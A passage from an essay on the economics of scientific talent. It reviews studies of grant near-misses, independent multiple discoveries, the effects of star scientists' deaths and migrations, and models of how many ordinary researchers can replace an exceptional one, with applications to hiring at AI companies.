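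Prizes have a much larger effect on later funding. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants who scored just above the cutoff for a Dutch early-career grant with those who scored just below it. Reviewers could hardly tell the two groups apart. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding, according to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, and they were 1.5 times as likely to be full professors. Later reviewers rated the winners more highly, but the winners were also more likely to keep applying, with 60% entering later competitions compared with 40% of those who narrowly missed out.

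More money does not necessarily mean better research. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019), makes a similar comparison among junior scientists applying to the US National Institutes of Health. Narrowly missing a grant raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's grant system by more than 10%. But the near-miss applicants who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners did. Part of the reason could be that the weaker losers had left, so Wang, Jones and Wang removed the weakest narrow winners until both groups had shrunk equally. The near-miss group was still ahead, and they concluded that failure had probably improved the scientists who persevered.

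This second finding may not hold widely. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated both analyses with data from six funding agencies. One referee called the evidence for a general Matthew effect very strong, but said the benefit of a setback seemed to come from only one agency, the Austrian Science Fund.

Cumulative advantage also cannot explain gaps among the youngest scientists, because it has not yet had time to affect them. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) cites a 1974 study by Allison and Stewart, who argued that cumulative advantage should make scientists more unequal as they age. The rival explanation, known as the sacred spark, is that some scientists are exceptional from the start.

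### What a record predicts

An extreme record usually comes from both high skill and good luck. The skill will continue, but the luck probably won't, so the person's later results will tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose that skill and luck each account for half of the variance in records. If someone's record is three standard deviations above average, then on average half of that lead, or 1.5 standard deviations of records, comes from skill. Skill varies less than records do, so this is about 2.1 standard deviations of skill, a level that about one person in 60 would reach. If records are lognormal with a σ of 1, the person's record is about 20 times the median, but the best estimate of their skill is only about 4.5 times the median.

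How much to discount a scientist's record for luck depends on how much evidence the record contains. The table applies the variances that Sinatra and colleagues found in physics to scientists whose records are three standard deviations above average.

| Papers in the record | Share of variation due to Q | Typical citations per paper, relative to the median scientist | Best estimate of Q, relative to the median scientist |
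|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 25 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 53% | 6.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 82% | 4.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 50 | 92% | 4.2 times | 3.7 times |

A candidate with one spectacular paper is therefore a weaker bet than one with 20 very good papers, even though the first record looks far more impressive. Two other studies support this. *Consistency pays off in science* (2022) tested ways of scoring scientists' careers on Nobel laureates and found that the best ones reward a steady stream of high-quality work. Among the programmers that Ibrahim and Zaki studied, the average impact of one random half of a person's projects correlated at only 0.29 with that of the other half when the sample included people with as few as three projects, and at 0.53 when the minimum was ten.

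A candidate from a very strong group is likely to fall back towards that group's average rather than the whole field's, so an employer can expect a smaller drop. But within such a group, differences between records are weaker evidence of skill. If selection cut the variance of log Q among a laboratory's staff from 0.21 to 0.05, Q would account for only about half of the variation in their 20-paper records, down from 82%.

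This problem is harder for AI companies, because many of their candidates have short public records and have done much of their best work in secret. Measures of ability that depend less on luck would help, such as mathematics olympiad scores, which predict later research output. Without such measures, a company that hires only people with extraordinary records should expect many of them to do work that is good but less extraordinary, even if they haven't changed.

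## Would the same discoveries have been made without the people who made them?

A very skilled researcher adds little to the pace of progress if a rival would have reached the same results a few weeks later. Some historians and sociologists think this is usually true, because different people have so often made the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor and becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

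Robert Merton claimed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), meaning discoveries that two or more people make independently. He thought that a discovery made by only one person was the exception that needed explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results that nobody else knew of at his death, and others later found them again. But Merton did not think that great scientists were dispensable. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually make, though it would take a considerable number of people to make them all.

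The law professor Mark Lemley applied the argument to patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). Patent law assumes that a lone genius solves problems that stump the experts. Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Howells and Katznelson charged that Lemley had left out critical facts, and defended that charge on the patent law website IPWatchdog (2011). Lemley answered in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that patent theory should fit the way inventors work, building on and racing against each other. Whoever is right about the individual cases, a survey of significant technologies can't show how often ordinary ones have several inventors.

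### What chance alone would produce

In the 1960s Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model of multiples, which Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, describes. A thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. If an apple gets μ hands on average, the Poisson formula gives the probability that it gets exactly k:

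P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Here μ is 1, so about 368 apples have no picker, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 19 have four or more. Of the 632 picked apples, 264 (42%) are multiples. The proportion of pickers involved in multiples is higher, because at least two people share each one. Of the 1,000 pickers, 632 (63%) choose an apple that somebody else would have picked without them. Chance therefore produces many multiples, but it also leaves more than a third of the apples unpicked.

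| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Chance that nobody makes the discovery | Multiples as a share of discoveries made | Chance that someone else would have made a given person's discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% | 6% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 63% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 95% |

The psychologist D. K. Simonton tested the model on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's, and summarizes the results in *Abstracts 1-199*. In 1978 Simonton found that the Poisson formula predicted almost all of the variation in how many multiples had two discoverers, three discoverers and so on. The formula also implied that many possible discoveries never happen. A second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, most strongly supported chance as the explanation, followed by the theory that discoveries are in the air.

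These results weaken the claim of inevitability, but they don't measure how many discoveries go unmade. The lists contain only multiples, so researchers have to infer μ from the proportions of doubles, triples and so on. Under the formula, there are μ/3 times as many triples as doubles. Different versions of the model fit those proportions equally well but give different estimates of how many discoveries nobody makes. Chance is also compatible with the view that ideas are in the air, since the state of knowledge and the number of people looking help to determine μ.

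### Are they really the same discovery?

Some critics think the lists exaggerate the number of multiples. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had confused general types with individual inventions. For example, Joseph Henry, Samuel Morse, Cooke and Wheatstone, and Steinheil all made different telegraphs. Don Patinkin and other historians compared supposed multiples closely and found that many differed in substance or in what their discoverers took them to mean. Patinkin concluded that individual scientists matter more than the long lists suggest.

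*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes a way to find multiples that relies on the judgment of scientists who use the results, rather than that of outsiders. When later papers repeatedly cite the same two papers inside the same pair of brackets, the scientists citing them are treating the two as sources for one finding. An early version of the method, in Bikard's thesis, found 578 recent discoveries by 1,246 teams. A later search of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, found 10,927 pairs. The papers in a pair have similar texts and often appear back to back in the same issue of a journal.

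Bikard also used such pairs to compare what happens after a discovery. In 39 cases where a university team and a company team had found the same thing, the company teams went on to produce more than three times as many inventions based on it as the university teams. So who makes a discovery can affect how many inventions follow from it, even when somebody else would have made it.

### How often does a rival turn up?

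A list of discoveries made independently by more than one person doesn't show how common they are unless we also count the discoveries made only once. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) reviews several attempts to measure this. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Although 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

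*Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter et al., 2020) looked for new technical terms in the field's papers. By Clancy's account, 197 of the 3,488 terms that lasted, or 5.6%, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate is nearer 2 or 3%, because some of those papers share an author. The figure for patents is far lower. From 1998 to 2014, the US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from that period.

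The best data come from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They must upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank before publishing it, and the database keeps it secret until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which a second team had uploaded the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. The second team had finished without seeing the first team's result, so it would have made the discovery without the first team. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5% of the total.

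In these races, the loser's structure usually came out within about six months of the winner's, because the loser had by definition uploaded before the winner's release, and release usually follows two to six months after uploading. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded a protein complex on March 27, 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded the same one on April 3. The Irvine structure became public on June 19 and the Leiden structure on August 21, so without the Irvine team, the structure would have come out 63 days later. The Leiden team had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team. Hill and Stein found the outcomes of races very hard to predict, with low-ranked teams sometimes beating high-ranked ones.

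But the 5% counts only rivals who had finished, not teams that were a year behind or gave up when they saw the winning paper. The figure also averages over all proteins, and scientists don't choose proteins at random. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on contested proteins received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most sought-after discoveries therefore have far more potential discoverers than the average one, which helps explain how Lemley's surveys and Hill and Stein's counts can both be right.

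### Near-simultaneous inventions in machine learning

Machine learning has several well-documented cases of researchers making the same discovery independently. One is the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, such as images, into a few random variables and to generate new examples from them. Its inventors had to pass the training signal through a random draw, so they rewrote the draw as a mean plus a spread multiplied by outside noise, which let training adjust the mean and the spread. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted this method on December 20, 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted theirs 27 days later. Kingma and Welling later acknowledged in their paper that the other team had worked independently.

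Two teams then extended the trick to choices among separate options, which a mean and a spread cannot describe. Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh posted a distribution for this purpose on November 2, 2016, and Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole posted the same distribution under another name the next day. In 2022, three groups published closely related ways of training a network to turn random noise into data along simple paths, on September 7, September 30 and October 6.

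The dates show when the teams published, but the teams may have had the ideas at different times. The November 2016 papers both appeared just before the deadline for the same conference, which would bring any two competing papers close together. Long gaps are also rare in the record because papers are shared online immediately, so a researcher who is six months behind reads the first paper and works on something else. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner similarly predicted in 1983 that better communication would make multiples rarer but closer together in time. These cases therefore show that several groups can be weeks apart on an important idea, but they don't show that this is usual.

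### Inevitable, but when?

An argument that a discovery was inevitable usually leaves its date open. In Merton's theory, as quoted in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, discoveries far apart in calendar time can still count as nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time". That is a reasonable way to study how societies produce knowledge, but it doesn't help a forecaster. If a technique would have appeared anyway, but ten years later, the field would have had to work without it for those ten years.

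Merton points out in a 1963 essay that nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warns that if a funder cuts the number to avoid duplicated work, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

Clancy turns the measured rates into waiting times. If someone drops a project and each year there is a 2 to 3% chance that somebody else publishes the result, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. For an important idea with a 10% yearly chance, it is 12%. The table extends this calculation. Its lowest rate is Clancy's rough estimate for patents, which assumes that at most 8% are reinvented in a decade.

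| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody has after 5 years | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% | 86 years |
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | Under 1% | 1 year |

The longest estimated waits are not very reliable, because the calculation assumes a constant yearly chance of discovery. That chance could rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers lose interest.

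Periods when scientists could not read each other's work offer a rough check on whether others would have made the same discoveries. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the topics of the two sides' papers gradually diverged. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that their American colleagues had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Clancy suspects that most of the lasting risk of missing discoveries comes from ideas that look important only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

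### Years of acceleration

A researcher's contribution to a discovery can be expressed as years of acceleration, meaning how much later the discovery would have happened without that researcher. For the Irvine team this is 63 days, or 0.17 years. If a discovery has no visible rival, the acceleration has to be estimated, for example from the median wait in the table.

The size of the discovery matters too. Suppose one researcher finds ten improvements that each raise efficiency by 5%, each three months before anyone else would have, and another finds a single improvement that doubles efficiency, two years early. If each improvement is one paper, the first researcher is ten times as productive by paper count. By size alone, the second is about 1.4 times as productive, because the ten small improvements multiply to a 1.63-fold gain, or 0.70 of a doubling. Multiplying each gain in doublings by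 the years of acceleration gives 0.18 for the first researcher and 2 for the second, a ratio of more than 11.

How long a discovery keeps the field ahead of where it would otherwise have been depends on how much later work needs it. If nothing builds on it, the lead ends when someone else would have found it. If all later work depends on it, each later result also arrives earlier, and the field keeps its full lead. The transformer probably falls between these cases. Much of the later work used it, but without it researchers would have spent the time improving other kinds of network.

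The gain from one more researcher also depends on how crowded the problem is. Suppose that each team working on a problem has a 10% chance per year of solving it, independently of the others. One team then takes about ten years on average, two take five, nine take 1.11 and ten take one. Removing one of two teams delays the solution by five years, but removing one of ten delays it by only about six weeks. The same team therefore saves about 45 times as much time on the less crowded problem. Choosing problems that few others are working on is one way research taste can speed up a field.

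Two adjustments raise the estimate of a researcher's contribution. First, a rival who steps in to make the missing discovery has less time for other work, so adding up a researcher's discoveries one at a time understates what the field would lose. Second, Hill and Stein found in a companion study that competition leads structural biologists to rush, so without one team, the other might have worked more slowly. But they also found that the rushed work was of lower quality.

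Secrecy complicates the measure for AI companies. When a company keeps a method secret, its competitors have to rediscover it, and the field as a whole doesn't benefit until they do. A discovery can therefore put one company a year ahead without speeding up the field.

These calculations all depend on a guess about what others would have done. Researchers can test that guess only when death or expulsion suddenly removes a leading scientist from a field, by seeing whether the remaining colleagues make the discoveries that scientist would have made.

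## What happens to a field when its best researchers leave or arrive?

When a leading scientist dies suddenly, the timing is unrelated to the state of the research, so economists can treat the death as a natural experiment. They compare the scientist's colleagues or field with similar colleagues or fields that lost nobody. Dismissals and waves of emigration allow the same comparison. These studies measure how much other people published or patented afterwards. They can't show whether somebody else made the discoveries the missing scientist would have made, because nobody knows what those were.

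A leading scientist, or star, can affect a field in three ways. Stars produce research of their own. They also improve the work of colleagues and students who pick up their ideas and methods, an effect economists call a spillover. And they influence which questions the field pursues and who gets its jobs, grants and journal space. A field that loses a star loses the star's research and spillovers, but without the star's influence, other people may be freer to try something different.

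### What co-authors lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studies the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. The 112 came from a pool of 10,349 scientists, about 5% of the profession, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or honors. They died at an average age of 57, and each had written papers with about 47 other faculty members at American medical schools. The paper compares these co-authors with similar scientists whose own eminent co-author had not died.

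They weighted each paper by how often the average article in its journal is cited. On this measure, the colleagues' output fell by about 8% after the death. Part of that drop is papers they would have written with the star, but their other work also fell by about 5%. The drop took three or four years to become clear and output never recovered, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

Azoulay and his co-authors then tried to tell whether stars mattered because of the help they gave or the control they had. If stars mattered mainly because they steered money towards their friends, colleagues should have lost more output when the star had sat on a grant panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Neither these colleagues nor the stars' former trainees lost more. The quarter of colleagues whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6.5%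 for the rest. Sharing a university with the star made no detectable difference. The evidence therefore favors help over control, although the data could not rule out that stars had influence over journal editors.

The losses add up because a star has so many co-authors. If 47 colleagues each lose 5% of the work they do without the star, the total equals the whole output of about 2.5 of them. The stars had published about 1.6 times as many papers as their co-authors, so on this rough count their help added more than their own papers did. The count overstates the stars' help because it includes a paper several times if several of the 47 wrote it together. It also leaves out anyone who gained from the death. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that another circle of scientists may grow to replace the one that shrinks.

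### Who moves in afterwards

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied a larger group of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, 41% of them suddenly, and followed whole subfields instead of individual colleagues. To define a subfield, they took a paper from the star's last five years and used the PubMed database to find articles on similar topics. For one 1998 paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, the database returned 72 related articles. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive.

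Not counting the star's own papers, the star's former co-authors published about 21% fewer articles in the star's subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The 21% decline is larger than the 8% in the earlier study because it covers only those subfields, and co-authors may have moved to other topics as well as publishing less. Co-authors wrote only about 11% of the articles in these subfields, so the smaller percentage rise among other researchers outweighed the co-authors' decline. Total output in the subfields rose by about 5%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

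The newcomers did good work. Among people who had never coauthored a paper with the star, the number of articles in the most-cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent ideas from outside it.

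The stars seem to have kept outsiders away, though rarely through direct control of grants or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In support, they found that outside publications rose by about 13% in subfields that lost one of the more highly cited stars, but by only about 4% in the others. After the death, the star's friends could still keep newcomers out. Outside publications rose by 14% where few of these friends had sat on grant panels, with no detectable rise where more of them had. These comparisons between kinds of subfield show only correlations, because fame and powerful friends were not assigned to stars at random.

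The study does not show that stars hold science back. The biggest gains came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum shortly before death, so it offers little evidence about the years when the star was building the subfield. A dominant figure may also help researchers in a young field agree on methods and assumptions. The newcomers' total output did not rise, because they wrote more in the dead star's subfields and less elsewhere, so part of the gain came at the expense of other subjects.

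### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The economist Fabian Waldinger used this difference to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed.

Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* found that losing good colleagues in the same department did not make the remaining professors less productive, but losing good co-authors did, wherever they worked. For doctoral students, the quality of their own department's faculty mattered a great deal to how they turned out. Young researchers who don't yet know anybody elsewhere depend on their own department, while professors can write to collaborators in other cities. The findings on professors fit the American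 evidence, in which working at the same university as the star made no difference but working on the same topics did.

Departments produced less after the dismissals, though the professors who stayed may have kept up their own output. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the damage did not last. Both effects are moderate for losses of that size.

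The two results are compatible because a department loses the work of the people who leave, and losing stars did the most harm. Even if the remaining professors publish as much as before, the department falls behind until it hires equally good replacements, and many of the best candidates had left the country.

The comparison with bombing is a limited guide to other fields. With funding, a university can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but it cannot replace a generation of physicists that quickly. Research in the 1930s also needed far less equipment than much of science does today, so an AI company that lost 10% of its experiment compute might suffer more than a German department that lost 10% of its rooms. The figures also cover only German departments, and many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, so they don't show the effect on world science.

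### Chemists who arrived in America

Some of those who fled were chemists, whose work is well recorded because companies patent so many chemical inventions. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. It remained high into the 1950s, according to *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

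The émigrés might have headed for the United States because their fields were already about to grow there. To address this possibility, Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed, whether or not they reached America, and again found a substantial increase. This version is less open to the objection because the German government didn't choose whom to dismiss by looking at American industry.

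Moser and colleagues found that the émigrés had this effect by drawing new researchers into their fields, not by making the inventors already there more productive. That leaves open where the new researchers came from. Suppose the émigrés' fields and the comparison fields would each have produced 100 patents, but inventors responsible for 13.5 patents moved from the comparison fields to the émigrés' fields. The totals would be 113.5 and 86.5, a gap of 31%, although the country produced no extra patents. If the newcomers would otherwise have worked outside research, the whole gain would be new to the country.

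### Mathematicians who arrived after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union sent more than 1,000 mathematicians abroad. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, traced 336 who settled in the United States. Between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 6.8 for Americans who had been active before 1990.

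Decades of isolation had led the two countries to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics. The newcomers therefore competed directly with some American mathematicians and hardly affected others. Borjas and Doran measured how closely the mix of subjects in each of 29,392 Americans' earlier papers matched the Soviet mix, then followed their output before and after 1992.

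Americans in Soviet-style subjects published fewer papers, were less likely to write a very highly cited one, and more often moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. Borjas and Doran put the loss at 2.2 papers over 17 years, about a third of the average. But that figure compares someone whose subjects matched the Soviet mix perfectly with someone whose subjects didn't match it at all, and few people were at either extreme. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the closest match was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

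The most likely reason is a shortage of faculty jobs and journal space. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new mathematics faculty jobs in 1991–92, when unemployment among new American doctorates in mathematics reached 12%. Mathematicians in countries that received few émigrés could still face more competition for journal space, which helps explain why the effects differed from country to country. The émigrés' students went on to publish more than students of other advisers at the same universities, but students of Americans in Soviet-style subjects lost more than these students gained.

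Borjas and Doran estimate that the Soviet émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, and they found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. However, 336 people were too few to increase it greatly. They published about 9,100 papers while the Americans in the sample published about 200,000. The total would have risen by less than 5% if the émigrés had displaced nobody, and by about 3.4% if each had displaced one average American. A gain of that size would be easy to miss in the totals but would still be a lot of papers for 336 jobs.

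The measure also makes a gain harder to detect. If journals print a fixed number of pages, better mathematicians can raise the quality of what appears but not the number of papers. Citations have a similar problem because readers have limited attention. A count of papers might not reflect the help that Persi Diaconis sought from a Soviet visitor, for example.

### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different people, and their findings can all be true of the same star researcher. When a star dies, co-authors who share the star's interests lose because they no longer get the star's help. Professors who only shared a building with the star lose little because they were getting little help. Outsiders who had stayed away from the star's field gain. When a star arrives, people who compete for the same jobs lose.

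The number of available positions also matters. American chemistry attracted new people after 1933, while the number of mathematics professorships hardly grew in the early 1990s. This may be why work by others increased after émigrés arrived in chemistry but decreased after they arrived in mathematics, although the studies also differ in period and in what they count. In neither case did the people already working in the newcomers' fields become more productive.

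In AI, researchers may be competing for shares of their company's limited experiment compute. If a company hires a star and gives that person compute that colleagues were using, the colleagues' output will fall. The company as a whole can still gain, but only if the star uses the compute better than they did or helps them enough to make up for what they lost.

### What a study of total progress would need

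Most of these studies compare one group of researchers with another, so they cannot distinguish an increase in total research from a shift of researchers between groups. When people leave the comparison group for the affected one, the first group shrinks as the second grows, and the gap between them overstates the gain. Only two of the studies try to estimate the total effect. In the 2019 study, Azoulay and colleagues followed the newcomers' work in all subjects and found no increase in their total output. Borjas and Doran found that the émigrés' papers roughly offset the Americans' losses. Both studies counted publications, so neither shows whether knowledge advanced faster.

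Deaths are better evidence on total progress than migration, because they remove a researcher from the whole world, not just from one country. But stars tend to die after their best-known work has spread. The 452 stars studied by Azoulay and colleagues had a median age of 61 and had published a median of 112 papers. Their deaths show what a field loses without their last years of work, which is probably much less than it would have lost if they had never become scientists. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that they could think of no experiment, "natural or otherwise", that would capture the benefits a star brings while alive.

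A convincing study would have to follow everyone who might move into or out of the field, including those who leave research, and use a measure of progress that is not limited by journals or grant budgets. It would have to run long enough to distinguish discoveries that came late from those that never came. It would also need a comparison field that did not benefit from the same ideas, which is hard to find when researchers publish everything.

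Algorithmic efficiency is a better measure of progress than most sciences have. Finding out who caused that progress is harder. AI researchers change employers often, but a move that helps one company may hurt another, and companies rarely disclose who worked on which method.

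## How many ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one?

Studies of scientists who die or emigrate show what a field loses or gains, but not how many other people could make up the difference. The number of ordinary researchers needed to replace an exceptional one depends on how the work of different people combines. Four simple models give very different numbers for the same gap in ability.

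Headcount estimates rely on the simplest model of how workers replace one another, which economists call efficiency units. In this model, each worker supplies some number of units of labor, and only the total matters. Five people can therefore replace a colleague who produces five times as much as each of them. This ratio is the same for easy and hard problems, and a company should hire whoever costs least per unit. The model reasonably describes work that can be divided among many people, such as cleaning data.

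### Superstars and weak links

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that many less talented people often can't replace one who is more talented. For example, hearing any number of mediocre singers doesn't make up for missing one great performance. Rosen wanted to explain why a few performers earn so much. A singer can record a song once and sell it to millions, so a slightly better singer can take most of the market.

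Perri (2014) points out in *Substitution and Superstars* that Rosen's formal model doesn't need the claim about mediocre singers. In the model, the most talented earn more because they produce and sell more. A star's income is therefore poor evidence that nobody could replace the star.

As with recorded music, everyone can use a published method at almost no extra cost. If one team finds a training method that saves 30% of the compute and another finds a rival method that saves 20%, everybody uses the first and the second adds nothing. But many improvements to AI training multiply together, so enough small ones together equal an exceptional one. Rosen's claim holds for methods that compete for the same place in the training process, such as rival network architectures.

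The third model, from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993), describes how workers' mistakes reduce a product's value. It is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other parts. A product requires a fixed number of tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's value that remains, on average, after that worker's mistakes, and output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. Ten workers with a q of 0.99 preserve about 90% of the value, while ten with a q of 0.95 preserve about 60%. Only one person can do each task in this model, so two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one.

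The model also predicts that a good worker adds more value on a team of other good workers. Raising one person's q from 0.9 to 0.99 preserves another 8% of the full value if the other nine workers are at 0.99, but only 3.5% if they are at 0.9. Strong teams therefore outbid weak ones for the best people, and workers of similar skill end up together. When tasks are done in sequence, the most skilled people work at the end, where a mistake destroys the most value. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt then added the face and hands.

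Quantity can still make up for quality if failed attempts use few resources, because a firm can repeat the whole process. Checking the results also helps. Suppose two people who each fail one time in ten do the same task independently, and a third person can tell which result is right. The task then fails only one time in 100, as it would with a single worker who fails that rarely. Mistakes do the most damage in research when nobody notices them, for example when a small bug makes a good idea look bad.

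### The best of many attempts

Much research works more like a search, in which most attempts fail and the field keeps the best. Suppose each attempt produces an idea of random quality, and only an idea above a certain level solves the problem. The quality of an ordinary researcher's ideas follows a normal distribution, and a better researcher's follows the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation. The exchange rate is the better researcher's chance of success per attempt divided by the ordinary researcher's.

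| Level the idea must reach (standard deviations) | Ordinary researcher's chance per attempt | Better researcher's chance per attempt | Ordinary attempts worth one better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 290 |

The number of ordinary researchers needed to replace an exceptional one rises with the difficulty of the problem. This is because the tail of a bell curve falls more and more steeply, so the same advantage matters more on harder problems. If a field solves its easy problems first, better researchers become more valuable over time, and an estimate that gives each researcher a fixed weight will miss the change.

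If idea quality follows a power law, the number of ordinary attempts needed to match one attempt by a better researcher doesn't depend on how good the idea must be, above a minimum. Suppose the chance that an idea exceeds a level x is (m/x)², where m sets the scale. A researcher with twice the m typically has ideas twice as good, and each is four times as likely to exceed any level above that researcher's minimum. Four ordinary attempts therefore produce as many such ideas, on average, as one attempt by the better researcher.

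A physicist at the 99th percentile of the Q model gets 2.9 times the median physicist's citations per paper, but how much more often this physicist writes an exceptional paper depends heavily on the distribution of luck. If luck is lognormal, this physicist's papers are about 11 times as likely as the median physicist's to reach a standard that the median physicist meets one time in 100, and about 45 times as likely to reach one that the median physicist meets one time in 10,000. If luck instead followed a power law with exponent 2, both figures would be about eight. Papers this good are too rare for the data to provide much evidence about which distribution is right.

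On the hardest problems, a researcher whose ideas vary widely in quality is worth more than one who is reliably good. Suppose idea quality is normally distributed, and one researcher's ideas are no better on average than anyone else's but have a 50% larger standard deviation. If solving a problem takes an idea 2 ordinary standard deviations above average, one attempt by this researcher is worth about four ordinary attempts. At 4 standard deviations it is worth about 120, and at 6 about 32,000.

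The model assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can recognize the best one. Researchers who have read the same papers tend to try the same things, so 43 of them may make far fewer than 43 different attempts. Repeated attempts by AI models have the same problem. If ordinary researchers would never think of an idea, no number of them will find it.

### Does science rest on a small elite?

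The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this claim in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by taking the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checking whose work it cited. According to Nintil, a blog that reviews the debate, physicists at nine leading departments made up 21% of the profession but received 60% of the citations. Physicists with at least one award made up 26% but received 70%.

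The Coles concluded that a fairly small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on. Their figures imply that award winners received about 6.6 times as many citations per person as everyone else. That gap is large but far below 290, and physicists without awards still produced 30% of the work these papers cited.

They also suggested, tentatively, that physics could train far fewer people without slowing down. They argued that less distinguished physicists did necessary work that many others could have done, whereas someone like Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace. Stephen Cole later found evidence against the suggestion. *Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) followed assistant professors hired by American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, when hiring rose sharply and then fell. The share of each year's recruits who published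 work that was cited at least once within three years hardly changed. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter the field.

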